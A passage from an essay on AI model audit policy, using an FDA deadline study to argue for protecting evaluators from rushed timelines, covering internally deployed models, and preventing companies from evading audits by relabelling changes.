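In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn compared drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. The drugs approved just before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later leaving the market for safety reasons, and 4.4 times the odds of later needing the FDA's most serious type of warning. Few drugs had these problems, so the estimates were imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.3 to 27.8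 for withdrawals.

FDA staff disputed the data, saying that the study contained errors and that they found no significant difference when they used the agency's own records. The researchers stood by their main conclusion, and in 2012 Carpenter and other colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline.

Even with perfect data, the comparison would not prove that deadlines caused bad decisions. Reviewers may settle easy cases early and spend longest on doubtful ones, which would turn out worse with or without a deadline. The effect is unsettled but plausible enough to justify some precautions, particularly because a small evaluator would have less protection from an impatient company than the FDA does.

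The most important precaution is to impose the deadline only on the company. Auditors should be free to report that they haven't finished, without losing money or future work. Their minimum working time should start when they have the final model and the documents they asked for, so that a company can't use up the time by answering slowly. Charnock and colleagues also recommend contracts that protect evaluators from lawsuits over good-faith work, and an evaluator that delays a valuable launch would need that protection.

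Rushing an audit weakens deterrence less than it weakens the search for honest mistakes. If an audit is certain to happen, a company that commits a violation still faces an expected loss of 10, even when the audit finds only a fifth of violations. But the same audit misses four out of five faults that the company doesn't know about, and the model then goes on sale with a completed audit. A rule that makes companies wait for an audit without setting a minimum depth could therefore leave the public more confident than it should be.

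A rule about release alone would also miss models that a company uses only internally, such as the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Stopping all training until an audit is complete would cover them, but it would leave very expensive computers idle. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators can test versions of a model while its training continues, so the default can be milder. If the assessment is late, the company could keep training the model but not let it act as an agent on internal systems. If a serious question remained open after another month, training would stop too.

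Companies would look for ways around any rule that requires audits of new models. They could call a new model a minor update, or split a large change into several that each seem too small to need an audit. Urgent security repairs should not have to wait for an audit, but a company could describe other changes as repairs. An outside body should therefore decide what counts as a new model, and auditors should check repairs afterwards.

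Developers will also object that careful companies would wait while their rivals released. This is a serious problem for a company that adopts the rule alone, and a good reason to put it into law. A company acting alone could start with a weaker rule that lets it release the model if it says prominently that the promised audit is unfinished. Similarly, Brundage and colleagues suggest that if a company refuses to show auditors something without a good reason, the auditors should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do. These weaker rules still leave the public exposed to an unaudited model, but they stop the company from presenting the auditors' silence as approval.
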